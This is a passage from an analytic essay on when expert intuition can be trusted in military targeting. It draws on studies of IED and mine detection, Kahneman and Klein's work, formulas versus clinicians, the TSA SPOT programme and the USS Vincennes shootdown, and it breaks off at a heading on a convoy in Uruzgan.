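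There is no count of the A-6s that gave Riley the same feeling, so his false alarm rate is unknown. His hit rate is almost unknown too, because he faced only one Silkworm, and an officer who could recognise just one in twenty would still have had a 5 per cent chance of recognising it. For four hours afterwards the crew feared that they had shot down an American plane. If they had, people would now cite the incident as an example of overconfidence.

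It is also unclear how much difference the hunch made, since Riley waited for the track's altitude before he fired. He watched the track closely from the first few seconds, when there were no other tracks to distract him, but the ship still almost ran out of time.

### Who finds roadside bombs

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, commanders kept hearing about people with a gift for spotting roadside bombs. The Pentagon's counter-bomb organisation paid for a study to find out whether the gift was real and who had it. Jennifer Murphy, the Army Research Institute psychologist who led the study, found that soldiers tended to attribute it to a "spidey sense", a feeling that something was out of place.

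Leipold (2009), in *Study aims to identify IED detection experts*, reports that 800 people each took 15 or 16 tests. AFCEA's *Scientists Search for Soldiers' Sixth Sense* gives the figures as 700 people and 14 tests, after a pilot study with about 300 of them. By either count, the study was very large for military research of this kind. The tests covered eyesight, memory, intelligence, personality and the ability to stay alert. The researchers compared the results with five measures of how well people found bombs: an outdoor course with imitation devices, photographs, a film of a walk through a mock Iraqi town, a video game, and ratings by fellow soldiers.

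Those who did best usually had both experience and ability. Many had hunted, and they tended to have good memories and long attention spans. Personality made little difference. Isegoria's *In Battle, Hunches Prove to Be Valuable* (2009), which reproduces part of a New York Times report, adds that many had superb depth perception, and that skill at spotting odd shapes in a busy background predicted performance on some of the simulations.

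A very few people who had never deployed also did remarkably well. On the outdoor course, they found devices designed to be almost invisible, which the researchers walking beside them had trouble spotting even with the answer key. Murphy saw only one such case herself. These cases suggest that some of what soldiers call a sixth sense is good eyesight and concentration, which don't depend on having seen many bombs.

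Other cues do depend on experience. Soldiers who drove the same road every day noticed when something had appeared or gone missing since the day before. They knew the tread marks of their own vehicles and could see where somebody else had driven. Good route-clearance crews removed rubbish and plants from the roadside to leave fewer hiding places and make anything new stand out. Isegoria quotes a soldier on a bomb that nobody could have spotted without knowing "what rubble in that part of Iraq looks like".

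The study can't show how well any of this worked on patrol. Murphy explained that incident records rarely named the person who first saw a device. Even when they did, they left out how many chances that person had had and how many bombs nobody found, so the researchers couldn't calculate a hit rate. The mock courses avoided this problem because the researchers knew where everything was, but Murphy pointed out that the courses couldn't reproduce the fear of being killed.

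### Learning the baseline

The Marine Corps tried to teach this way of looking in its Combat Hunter course, which began in 2007 and drew on the skills of hunters, trackers and police officers. Marines learn to work out the baseline of a place, meaning what is normal there, and then to look for departures from it. In a market, the baseline might include how crowded it is at nine in the morning, where children play and how people react to a patrol. If the market is usually busy at nine, an empty street at that hour would be an anomaly.

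This fits the recognition-primed decision model. According to the National Research Council's *Improving the Decision Making Abilities of Small Unit Leaders* (2012), the Marine Corps had subscribed to that model "in varying degrees" for two decades. Combat Hunter trains Marines to deliberately form the expectations that the model describes, instead of waiting to acquire them through experience.

Some indirect evidence suggests that knowing the baseline matters. Murphy told Leipold that most casualties from roadside bombs came at the beginning and end of a tour. She attributed the early ones to soldiers still learning their surroundings and the later ones to soldiers thinking about home. But new arrivals are inexperienced in other ways too, so the pattern doesn't isolate the effect of local knowledge.

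Such a course is hard to evaluate. When the US Army considered adopting a similar programme, Advanced Situational Awareness Training, in 2014, evaluators measured how soldiers reacted to it, what they knew of its principles and how they applied them. These measures are sensible, but a soldier can learn the vocabulary of baselines and anomalies without finding more bombs. The method could also produce many false alarms. Streets go quiet for funerals and football matches, and a Marine who has been in town for two weeks may not know when one is happening. People trained to look for a baseline still have to learn what is normal in each new place.

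### Listening for mines

The strongest evidence that experts use valid cues, and that other people can learn them, comes from mine clearance. The US Army's standard detector at the time, the AN/PSS-12, was a hand-held metal detector that signalled through sound. Some mines contain very little metal, and soldiers with standard training were bad at finding them. In abstracts, the psychologist Staszewski describes their detection rates as "dangerously low". A few highly experienced operators using the same equipment found over 90 per cent of both high-metal and low-metal mines.

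Staszewski (1999), in *Information processing analysis of human land mine detection skill*, studied two such operators by watching them search. This avoids a weakness of interviews, since an operator can demonstrate a technique without being able to explain it. Riley's mistake about acceleration would have done less harm in a study like this. The experts' technique differed from the Army's procedure. According to Scientific American, they used the clicks they heard to build a mental picture of the buried object's outline, which they compared with outlines they knew.

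Staszewski turned this into a training programme. After 12 to 15 extra hours of practice, combat engineers found 85 to 95 per cent of simulated mines and 97 to 100 per cent of defused real ones. This was a large improvement, since earlier rates for low-metal mines had been low enough to alarm the researchers. The engineers achieved it without a better detector, by learning to interpret information in the sound that most operators hadn't known how to use.

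These results come from tests in which the engineers knew there were mines to find. An operator could also reach a high hit rate by stopping at every nail, but the search would be much slower. The skill also fades without practice. Operators using a later detector that added radar found a smaller share of simulated mines after a break of as little as 30 days.

Concentrating on an instrument may also make operators miss obvious visual cues, such as disturbed soil. Schweitzer and Davison (2014), in *Tracker Mindset for Explosive Device Emplacement*, report that operators attending to a detector's sound were surprisingly unaware of visible signs that someone had buried a mine, and sometimes of the mine itself. They interviewed trackers and others who search natural landscapes for a living, built a course from their methods, and tried it on 28 soldier-engineers. Staszewski, Davison and colleagues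 (2008), in *Using Expert Knowledge to Identify Visual Cues for Landmine Detection*, had already explored whether eyesight could supplement the detector.

### Six types of cue

Most of the cues in these studies, like the smoke that did not turn white at the plastics factory, mean little without further knowledge.

Sometimes the cue is a disagreement between two sources, and the expert has to decide which to believe. The neonatal nurses sometimes suspected an infection when the test was negative, and Klein recounts that the test usually came back positive the next day. At other times an expert disregards a source, as Riley did when he drew no conclusion from the missing identification signal.

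The table sorts the cues into six types, which overlap somewhat. The right-hand column gives the knowledge that makes each observation a cue.

| Type of cue | Documented example | What the person has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Missing expected event | An approaching aircraft doesn't answer a warship's radio warnings | Whether the pilot can probably hear them |
| Change over time | A road has tread marks that the unit's own vehicles didn't make | What the unit's treads look like, and how the road looked yesterday |
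| Mismatch between sources | A premature baby looks ill to a nurse, but the test for infection is negative | What early infection looks like, and that the test may lag behind |
| Local and social meaning | Rubble by an Iraqi road hides a bomb and doesn't look like the local rubble | What rubble looks like in that area |
| Doubt about the source itself | A track gives no identification signal, but this doesn't show that it is hostile | That returning A-6 pilots often switched the signal on late |
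| Bodily or sensory signals | The sounds of a metal detector trace the outline of a buried object | The outlines that different mines produce |

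## When expert intuition can be trusted

A soldier learns what local rubble looks like by seeing a lot of it and sometimes finding out what was underneath. Many people with strong hunches have never had that chance. Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition develops only when the environment offers valid cues and the person gets enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them.

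### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

An environment's validity is how stable the relation is between observable cues and what turns out to be true. A burning building very probably shows some sign before it collapses, so a fire officer has something to learn. Someone picking shares has much less to learn, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Long-range political forecasting seems to have about as little validity. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied experts' forecasts for about 15 years and found them no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

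An environment can be valid and still uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but playing well reliably improves the odds, and Kahneman and Klein put warfare in the same category as poker for this reason. That category doesn't help much with the compound, because war includes tasks as different as recognising a tank and guessing what a man intends to do, and the cues may be far better for one than for the other.

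The amount of practice people need also varies. A child learns to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples, while chess masters take about 10,000 hours. But hours alone aren't enough. Larrick and Feiler (2015) point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that an astrologer can reason consistently about the stars and still make predictions that bear no relation to what happens. They count people as experts only if they repeatedly perform better than others. By that standard, the analyst's two years of watching compounds count as practice only if she sometimes found out what was in them.

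### Why confidence is a poor guide

Sound hunches don't feel different from unsound ones. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training, and after each interview he felt sure that he knew the man and could predict how well he would do in training. Figures from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He named this the illusion of validity.

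According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together, even when the evidence is poor. Several weak facts that repeat each other can make someone very sure. At the compound, the truck, the phone and the crates all suggest a weapons store. But if one visitor brought all three, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and an officer reading the summary may not realise this. Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90 per cent confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70 per cent of the time.

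The analyst therefore can't decide whether to trust her intuition by asking herself how sure she is. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein recommended treating a gut feeling as an important data point and then deliberately checking it, preferably by looking for evidence that would rule it out. Kahneman agreed that nobody should take intuitions at face value, but said that people under time pressure have to follow them. He trusts experts mainly on things they have dealt with many times, and is warier than Klein of their intuitions about nearly unique problems.

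### Skill at some tasks and not others

Professionals are often skilled at some of their tasks but not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors may be good at judging hard figures, such as what customers owe a company, and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein think most professions are like this, and that neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily tell where the skill stops.

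Klein came to the idea thinking of a doctor who meets a disease unlike any she has seen, and he counts noticing that it is strange as part of her expertise. Kahneman was thinking of people who apply their knowledge to a task it doesn't suit, such as a financial analyst who understands a company well and so feels able to say whether its shares are cheap. The analyst watching the compound could do both in one morning. She might be right that it doesn't look like a weapons store, and then feel able to predict what its owner will do next week when she has no idea.

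In his review *Competence in experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau compared occupations and found evidence of expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, insurance analysts and photo interpreters. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

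Photo interpreters and intelligence analysts ended up on opposite lists, even though they may well work on the same target. Shanteau's explanation was that the task matters more than the person. People do better when outcomes are predictable, when they get good feedback, and when the thing they are judging stays the same while they judge it. A parked missile launcher meets the last condition, unlike a suspect's plans. Johnston, in *Reducing Analytic Error*, similarly found that intelligence experts outperform novices at recognising patterns but make unreliable forecasts.

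The lists are a rough guide, though. Shanteau observed that one group of researchers had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, while another had mostly studied experts on static problems such as physics. Those groups also tend to judge experts by different standards. Researchers sceptical of intuition often compare an expert with the best available formula, while researchers who admire it compare an expert with other people in the same job. This difference could explain some of the gap between the lists. An intelligence analyst also does many different tasks, and the average for her occupation doesn't show which of them she does well.

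### When feedback misleads

The psychologist Robin Hogarth used the term "wicked" for learning environments in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. He introduced the idea with the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for detecting typhoid before other doctors could. The physician relied on the look of the tongue, which he felt with his fingers before making each prediction. His predictions always came true because he didn't wash his hands and was giving his patients typhoid. In a "kind" environment, people get plenty of accurate feedback on each judgement.

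Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, compare the cases a person learns from with the cases that person later has to judge. If the two sets differ only by chance, the environment is kind, although a lot of random noise can still make prediction hard. If they differ systematically, it is wicked. The paper's running example, a personnel manager who selects job applicants with a test, applies fairly easily to targeting.

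A manager who hires only people with high scores never finds out how the others would have done. Similarly, targeting staff learn something about the buildings they strike and very little about the ones they reject. An analyst who kept rejecting real weapons stores might go for years without learning of the mistakes.

The pool of applicants can also change without the manager noticing, perhaps because a local university has lowered its standards. In war, the enemy can cause such a change deliberately. Once fighters learn that trucks attract drones, they may move weapons by donkey, and most of the trucks still on the road will not be carrying weapons.

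Finally, the manager may give new recruits such good mentors that they do well whatever their scores, which makes the test look better than it is. The typhoid doctor's case was an extreme version of this. If staff record the men killed in a strike on the compound as fighters because they were at a weapons store, every strike recorded this way would appear to confirm the judgement behind it, and the people making those judgements would grow more confident.

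More experience won't necessarily correct these errors, because the new cases can be biased in the same way as the old ones. Hogarth and colleagues suggest building kind environments. In one set of experiments, people watched the outcomes of a chance process one after another and then judged probabilities quite accurately, on problems that most people get wrong when working from a written description. A mine-detection course is kind in the same way, because the instructors know where they buried the mines.

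### The case for formulas

Even when people have useful information, they may combine it badly. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued this in 1954 after reviewing about 20 studies that compared predictions by professionals, mainly clinical psychologists, with those from simple statistical rules. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) report that the statistical method did at least as well in every study, once later critics had corrected the scoring of one that seemed to favour the clinicians.

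The rules could be very crude. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 favourable factors each of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois had, weighting each factor equally. Three prison psychiatrists who made their own predictions were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

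Later work suggests one reason formulas do well. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on 11 scales of a personality test. For each clinician, he worked out the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that clinician's answers. He then tested the clinicians and their formulas on new cases, and the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Each formula was fitted only to its clinician's answers, but it applied the same weights every time, whereas people shown the same case twice often give different answers.

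*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared predictions by formulas and clinicians across 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly better in 63 studies, the clinician was better in 8, and there was no real difference in 65. A clear difference meant getting about 60 per cent of answers right rather than 50. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate.

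The clinicians lost even though they had all the formula's information and more in most of the studies. Training and experience made little difference. Grove and Meehl, who published an early count from the same review, found no field in which clinicians reliably won. They thought chance and the clinicians' extra information probably explained the eight exceptions.

This is strong evidence against letting people make the final prediction in such fields, but it bears less directly on the analyst's doubt. The review reasonably excluded comparisons in which clinicians could decline to judge hard cases while the formula had to answer them all. But an analyst who asks for another look at one compound and lets the rest of the list through is doing something similar to what those clinicians did. Averages over many cases also do not settle how to handle a broken-leg cue, a rare, decisive fact that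 a person knows and a statistical model does not use.

Some of the formulas that outperformed experts also depended on human impressions. One that predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock used 30 ratings, several of them quite vague, and still beat the psychiatric staff by a wide margin. So a person can be good at noticing things but bad at weighing them, in which case a system might leave the noticing to people and automate the weighing.

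### How Kahneman and Klein read the evidence

Klein has spent his career admiring experts, and Kahneman enjoyed seeing them proved wrong, but they interpreted the findings of Grove and colleagues the same way. They agreed that the studies show people do worse than formulas in low-validity environments, where the cues are weak. The formulas in those studies were often wrong too, but less often than the people. Kahneman and Klein knew of no study in the tradition Meehl started in which clinicians had missed a highly valid cue that the formula used. They thought such a result unlikely, because people usually find simple, valid cues if they have enough experience and quick feedback.

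They concluded that formulas clearly outperform people in two very different situations. When validity is low, a formula can pick up weak regularities and apply them consistently. When validity is very high, as in running the trains between airport terminals, almost anybody could do the task, but people's attention lapses.

Kahneman and Klein set five conditions for replacing human judgement with a formula: the right variables are known, the outcome can be measured reliably, there are enough similar cases, the benefits justify the cost, and changing conditions are unlikely to make the formula obsolete. They add that people should keep supervising the formula, but admit that people become less vigilant once it replaces their judgement.

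Personal loans meet these requirements fairly well. Few borrowers default, which makes defaults hard to predict, but a bank has records of many similar loans and knows which ones customers repaid. Kahneman and Klein consider replacing loan officers with formulas an unequivocal improvement. Targeting staff have no comparable records, and unlike most borrowers, the enemy studies the system and changes its behaviour to defeat it.

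### Five targeting tasks

Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting expert intuition are specific enough to apply to individual targeting tasks, though the two didn't rate such tasks themselves. The useful question for each task is what feedback, if any, the operator gets.

**Identifying an aircraft track.** Aircraft obey physics and mostly keep to routes and schedules, so ordinary traffic is quite predictable. An officer sees a great deal of it and usually finds out what it was, because the airliner flies on and the returning bomber lands. Attacks are much rarer. Michael Riley of HMS Gloucester had seen many A-6s by the time he saw his only Silkworm missile. An officer in his position could become very good at noticing that a track isn't normal without learning to tell what it is. Simulators can supply attacks and immediate feedback, but the officer then learns what the scenario's writers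 think an attack looks like.

Software is well suited to parts of this job. It can measure height and speed and apply the same rule at five in the morning as at noon, and it wouldn't have swapped two digits of the track number, as the Gloucester's weapons director did. It is less suited to judging a pilot's intent, because real attacks are too few to supply many similar cases, and a rule that treats a missing identification signal as suspicious becomes less reliable once friendly pilots start leaving theirs off.

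Buried bombs leave real cues, because digging disturbs the ground and whoever plants them needs somewhere to hide them. A soldier who stops at a suspicious patch of road usually learns within the hour whether it held a bomb. Feedback on misses is much less reliable. Some missed bombs explode, but a patrol may never learn about one that doesn't. The soldier therefore gets a better idea of his false alarms than of his hit rate. Practice lanes solve this problem, which may be partly why Staszewski's engineers improved so quickly.

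A formula could do well with factory-made mines, which come in a limited number of types. Home-made bombs are harder because the people who plant them can change the design after every discovery. The soldiers' knowledge can go out of date for the same reason.

Judging by Shanteau's lists, experts have their best record in reading images. The object stays still, the interpreter can look at it for as long as necessary, and a later picture or a report from the ground can confirm what it was. There may also be thousands of examples of each type of vehicle. These same conditions make image reading a good task for software.

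Two limits apply to both people and programs. Interpreters often learn the "right answers" from other interpreters, so if everyone has mistaken one kind of water tanker for a fuel truck, training on those answers will spread the mistake. Skill at identifying objects also may not extend to judging what they are for. The analyst may be excellent at identifying the truck in the yard, but she probably gets less feedback on her judgements about whether the yard is a weapons store.

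Analysts might infer hostile intent from a pattern of life, which is a picture of a person's or place's routine built up from surveillance. They might decide, for example, that a man who visits certain houses at night, changes phones and avoids main roads is a fighter. But smugglers, adulterers and frightened people may do the same, and fighters who know drones are watching have good reason to look ordinary. The cues presumably have some value, but they are weak and change over time.

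The feedback is even worse. If staff leave the man alone and nothing happens, he may have been innocent or just careful. If they kill him, they usually lose the chance to learn what he was planning. An arrest and trial could provide an answer, but only for the people staff chose to arrest. An analyst could do this work for ten years and become more confident without becoming more accurate.

A formula needs a reliable record of who was hostile, and nobody has one here, so Kahneman and Klein's preference for formulas where cues are weak does not favour software. Without that record, a program would learn to reproduce earlier suspicions consistently. Neither the analyst nor the program meets the conditions for trust, so it is probably sensible to require another kind of evidence, such as an intercepted order, before anyone acts on the pattern.

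Counting people in and out of a building is a simple and fairly valid way to estimate who is inside, if somebody watches every door without a break. The count misses anyone who was inside before the watch began and hasn't come out, and some people, such as the very old and the very young, may not leave for days. Software can count as well as a person, without lapses from boredom. Neither software nor an analyst can count people the camera never saw, but the analyst might notice washing on the line and infer that a family lives there.

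The feedback on an estimate of who is inside a house depends on whether troops raid it or aircraft strike it. Troops who search the house know within minutes how many people were in it, but after an air strike, staff may see only a collapsed roof. An analyst who supports raids could therefore become good at estimating who is inside, while a colleague with the same screen and training who works only on air strikes might learn almost nothing.

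### A test of intuition about intent

The effort to read hostile intent from behaviour at airports is unusually well documented. In 2007 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began a nationwide programme, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). Its officers watched people in the security queue for signs of stress, fear or deception, and were meant to compare those signs with what was normal for that airport. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed SPOT several times. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) puts the programme's cost by then at about $900 million.

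The officers had less than 30 seconds to assess an average passenger. They had learned 94 signs, each worth a number of points. If a passenger scored enough points, the officers searched them and engaged them in casual conversation. If the score was higher still, they called the police. This method is more formal than a hunch, but it also assumes that people who mean harm show signs that a trained observer can spot.

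GAO found little support for that assumption. It reviewed four meta-analyses, covering more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years, and reported that people who judge from behaviour alone detect deception about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People with training in fields such as law enforcement did no better than people without it. In experiments, liars tended to move less, although most people expect them to fidget. GAO found hardly any research on whether behaviour reveals plans to attack, which is a different question from whether it reveals lying.

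The officers also disagreed with each other. Over two years, their referral rates ranged from zero to 26 per 160 hours worked. The airport where they worked explained more of this variation than anything else GAO examined, which might be partly because passengers differed between airports. But 21 of the 25 officers GAO interviewed said colleagues could interpret certain behaviours differently.

At 49 airports in 2011 and 2012, officers referred about 61,000 passengers for extra screening. They called the police about 8,700 of them, and the police arrested 365, or 0.6 per cent of those referred for screening. Arrests are also a poor measure of success. According to a TSA document obtained by The Intercept (2015), nearly 90 per cent of the arrests in one five-week period at a major airport in 2007 were for being in the country illegally. The officers may have noticed real nervousness but failed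 to identify its cause correctly, or at least usefully.

According to a summary by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, GAO also found in 2010 that at least 16 people allegedly involved in terrorist plots had passed through SPOT airports at least 23 times, and that the programme caught none of them. These figures can't be turned into a hit rate, because some of those people may not have been planning anything on the day they travelled, and an officer may not have been watching.

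Some evidence supports SPOT. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs TSA, published a study in 2011 in which SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the outcome used to define high risk. GAO's own analysis of the data found that 18 of 41 indicators were associated with at least one such outcome. The department rejected GAO's advice to limit funding and called some of GAO's conclusions misleading.

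But the study had serious flaws. The officers knew which passengers they had picked at random and may have searched them less carefully. Random passengers also started with few or no points, while SPOT passengers started with enough to trigger a search, yet both groups needed the same score before an officer called the police. SPOT passengers were therefore more likely to meet a police officer, which had to happen before they could be arrested.

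GAO also describes a small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country. Passengers whom officers chose for their behaviour were more likely than random passengers to face further questioning. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the chosen passengers with people who looked similar. The officers had apparently been responding to appearance while believing they were responding to behaviour. An analyst watching men in a foreign village could make the same mistake.

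TSA later shortened its list to 36 indicators and cited 178 sources in support. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found valid evidence for eight of the indicators, in three of the sources. Most of the other sources were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and presentations.

Some people may still be able to read intent. The officers had half a minute with each stranger, while a drone crew may watch one man for weeks. But TSA officials told GAO that other agencies rarely, if ever, informed them how their investigations of referred passengers had ended. Without that feedback, even a gifted officer would have had no way to improve, and observing people for longer doesn't supply it.

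### What a reviewer's flags are worth

In the earlier invented list of 1,000 proposed targets, 20 were wrong. If a reviewer flags 60 per cent of the wrong targets and 5 per cent of the sound ones, she flags 12 wrong targets and 49 sound ones, so about four in five of her flags are mistaken. The table compares her with a second imaginary reviewer, who also flags 5 per cent of the sound targets but only 20 per cent of the wrong ones.

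| | Hit rate 60% | Hit rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets flagged | 12 | 4 |
| Sound targets flagged | 49 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are right | 20% (12 of 61) | 8% (4 of 53) |
| Wrong targets among those not flagged | 8 of 939 | 16 of 947 |
| Sound targets given up for each mistake avoided, if staff drop every flagged target | 4.1 | 12.3 |
| Drone hours for each mistake found, if staff spend two hours on every flagged target | 10 | 27 |

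If staff drop every target the first reviewer flags, they give up about four sound targets for each wrong one they avoid striking. That is worthwhile if striking a wrong target is more than about four times as bad as failing to strike a sound one. With a hit rate of 20 per cent, it would have to be more than twelve times as bad. The threshold is the false alarm rate times the share of targets that are sound, divided by the hit rate times the share that are wrong. For the first reviewer, that is (0.05 × 0.98) ÷ (0.60 × 0.02), or about 4.1.

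Many people would accept either drawback for a strike on a house that may hold a family, but a warship's crew can't let even one real missile through.

When there is time for a second look, that is usually the better use of a flag. If each second look takes two drone hours and always reveals the truth, checking the first reviewer's flags takes 122 hours and catches 12 mistakes, or about ten hours per mistake. Checking the second reviewer's flags takes 106 hours and catches four, or about 27 hours per mistake. Checking the whole list would take 2,000 hours, or 100 per mistake, so even the weaker reviewer's flags are much better than none. Real second looks will sometimes fail, which raises the hours per mistake caught in all three cases.

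The weaker reviewer could do more harm than good if an approver takes her lack of objection as clearance and checks less carefully. Before her review, 2 per cent of the targets were wrong, and 1.7 per cent of those she passes are still wrong.

The flags are worthless when the hit rate falls to the false alarm rate, here 5 per cent. The reviewer would then flag one wrong target and 49 sound ones, the same result expected from picking 50 targets at random. The airport evidence does not show that reviewers judging intent do much better than this.

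Staff would also have trouble telling which reviewer they had. If they recheck only the flagged targets, they will learn that 12 of the first reviewer's 61 flags were right, but they won't see the eight mistakes she missed, so they can't work out her hit rate. Checking a random hundred of the targets she passed would probably turn up one mistake or none. It would take less work to mix some targets that staff already know are wrong into her list and count how many she flags.

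## How expert intuition has failed in targeting

Investigators have reconstructed a few mistaken strikes in enough detail to show how experienced people come to accept a wrong target. In the three strikes below, people, not software, misread what they saw. In the first two, someone reported signs of civilians before anyone fired.

### The Vincennes and Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines share with the Iranian air force. The plane was on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and its route passed almost directly over the ship. Seven minutes after take-off, two of the ship's missiles hit it, killing all 290 people on board.

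Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation reported in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He could check the crew's memories against the ship's tapes, a better record than exists for most stories about intuition. The tapes had recorded the radar data and much of what operators called up on their consoles.

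The first mistake concerned the plane's transponder, which answers a ship's query with a code. The Airbus sent the kind of code airliners use, but an operator on the Vincennes briefly saw a second, military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had selected the plane at take-off and left his equipment set to receive signals from the airport's distance, so the code may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. He announced a possible F-14, and another operator put that label on the large screen. About a minute later, the crew told the ship's headquarters that they would fire if the plane came within 20 nautical miles.

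Captain Will Rogers and his crew had several other cues.

| Cue | The facts | How the crew read it |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Rose steadily to 13,500 feet | Several operators reported a descent shortly before the launch |
| Speed | Rose gradually to about 385 knots, while Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400 | Rogers counted the increase as threatening |
| Route | Inside a civil air corridor 20 miles wide, but 3 or 4 miles off the centre line | Rogers had seen airliners keep to the centre line, so he counted this against the plane |
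| Timetable | A scheduled flight, 27 minutes late | An operator looked at the timetable, but the crew didn't match the plane to the flight |
| Radio | No answer to warnings, probably because the pilots were busy with the climb and not listening to the emergency channel | The crew took the silence as hostile |
| Radar emissions | The ship detected none | Rogers held his fire at 20 miles because of this, but also knew that an F-14 can fly with its radar off |

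About three minutes before the launch, an officer who had been watching the plane climb jumped up and told Rogers and his air-warfare adviser that it was "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard. He was also directing a gun battle, one of his two main guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply that books fell off the desks.

Rogers had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend, and Iranian fighters had taken off during a battle in April. But Iranian fighters had rarely attacked ships since August 1986, and there was no record of an F-14 bombing one. The crew had also had only five weeks in the Gulf to learn what normal traffic looked like.

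The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away and tracked the same plane. Her captain, David Carlson, judged that it was no threat, partly because it was emitting no fighter radar and partly because he thought an F-14 could do little to a ship. In the U.S. Naval Institute's words, he thought the plane "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". Two of his crew remembered identifying it as a civilian flight and telling their tactical officer, who didn't remember hearing them. Carlson had an easier job than Rogers, because the plane wasn't heading for his ship and he wasn't in a gun battle. But the comparison does show that an officer could look at the available cues and not conclude that the plane was a fighter.

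### Scenario fulfilment

As the plane came within about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator repeatedly reported that it was losing height and gaining speed, and by the end he was shouting. His own console should have been showing the opposite. Rogers's air-warfare adviser also had the altitude in front of him, but he passed the reports on without checking them. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report, Rogers decided to fire.

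Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain this. Drawing on their advice, he concluded that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role, and that the coordinator seemed to have made the evidence fit a story he already believed. The investigation called this scenario fulfilment. The person perceives or remembers new information as what the story requires, without lying or ignoring the screen.

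On this account, the crew had called the plane an F-14 minutes before the false report that it was descending, and the report then reinforced their belief that it was a fighter. The senior officers who reviewed Fogarty's work disagreed about how much the report mattered. General George Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that altitude alone would have settled the matter, since the crew would still have had an unidentified aircraft closing on them. Fogarty himself thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer.

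The diagnosis is also disputed, and *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) compares the competing explanations. Five people at five consoles described a descent, and Rogers later quoted the medical team as finding it "highly implausible" that so many experienced people would share one distortion. But their accounts may not have been independent, because the coordinator was calling out his reports on a circuit that others could hear. Faulty memory probably added to the agreement. One supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet at a range of six miles, but the tapes put the plane at that height only as it was falling, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

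Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain who studied the case for a master's thesis, argued that the crew had mixed up two track numbers and were reading the altitude of an American A-6 that really was descending, which is another explanation that doesn't depend on stress. It is quite plausible because the airliner's number had changed from 4474 to 4131 early in its flight. According to the U.S. Department of Defense timeline, an operator called up 4474 about two minutes before the launch and got an aircraft 110 miles away. In the Navy's later simulator sessions, Hutchins and Kowalski saw a team repeatedly give a neutral aircraft's number when they meant a hostile one. However, the timeline includes only one such look-up on the Vincennes, so it is hard to see how the mix-up could account for all five people.

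### The case against blaming bias

The shootdown helped launch naturalistic decision research, the study of how experts decide in real working conditions. According to Kahneman and Klein, the Navy responded to the disaster by funding research on decisions under stress, and the field then took shape at a 1989 meeting of 30 researchers. Several of these researchers thought the investigators had been too quick to blame the crew's thinking. Marvin Cohen raised six challenges to the prevailing view of decision bias in a chapter of Klein's *Decision Making in Action* (1993).

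Klein objected that a bias towards the expected "explains too much". It would fit either outcome, so it doesn't explain why the Vincennes fired. An Iraqi aircraft had attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake in 1987. If the Vincennes had held its fire and been attacked too, critics could have said that the crew expected an airliner and so failed to recognise a fighter.

Klein put much of the blame on the display. The large screens that Rogers and his adviser were watching could not show altitude in real time. It appeared only as a number on a small read-out, so an officer had to remember earlier values to see a change. Crist complained that a quick look at the read-out would have shown the adviser that the plane was climbing, but he would have needed two looks to see a climb. One look would have shown only a height of about 12,000 feet, though that might have made him question the reports.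 Crowe defended the crew but recommended that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

The display explains why it was easy to miss the climb. It explains less well why several people reported a descent, which is a more specific error than not knowing. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, cites a 1993 study of naval personnel trained in air defence, which found strong evidence of confirmation bias and other biases in their normal duties. The display and confirmation bias probably both contributed, because a crew that has to reconstruct a trend from memory can more easily reconstruct the one it expects.

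### The convoy in Uruzgan

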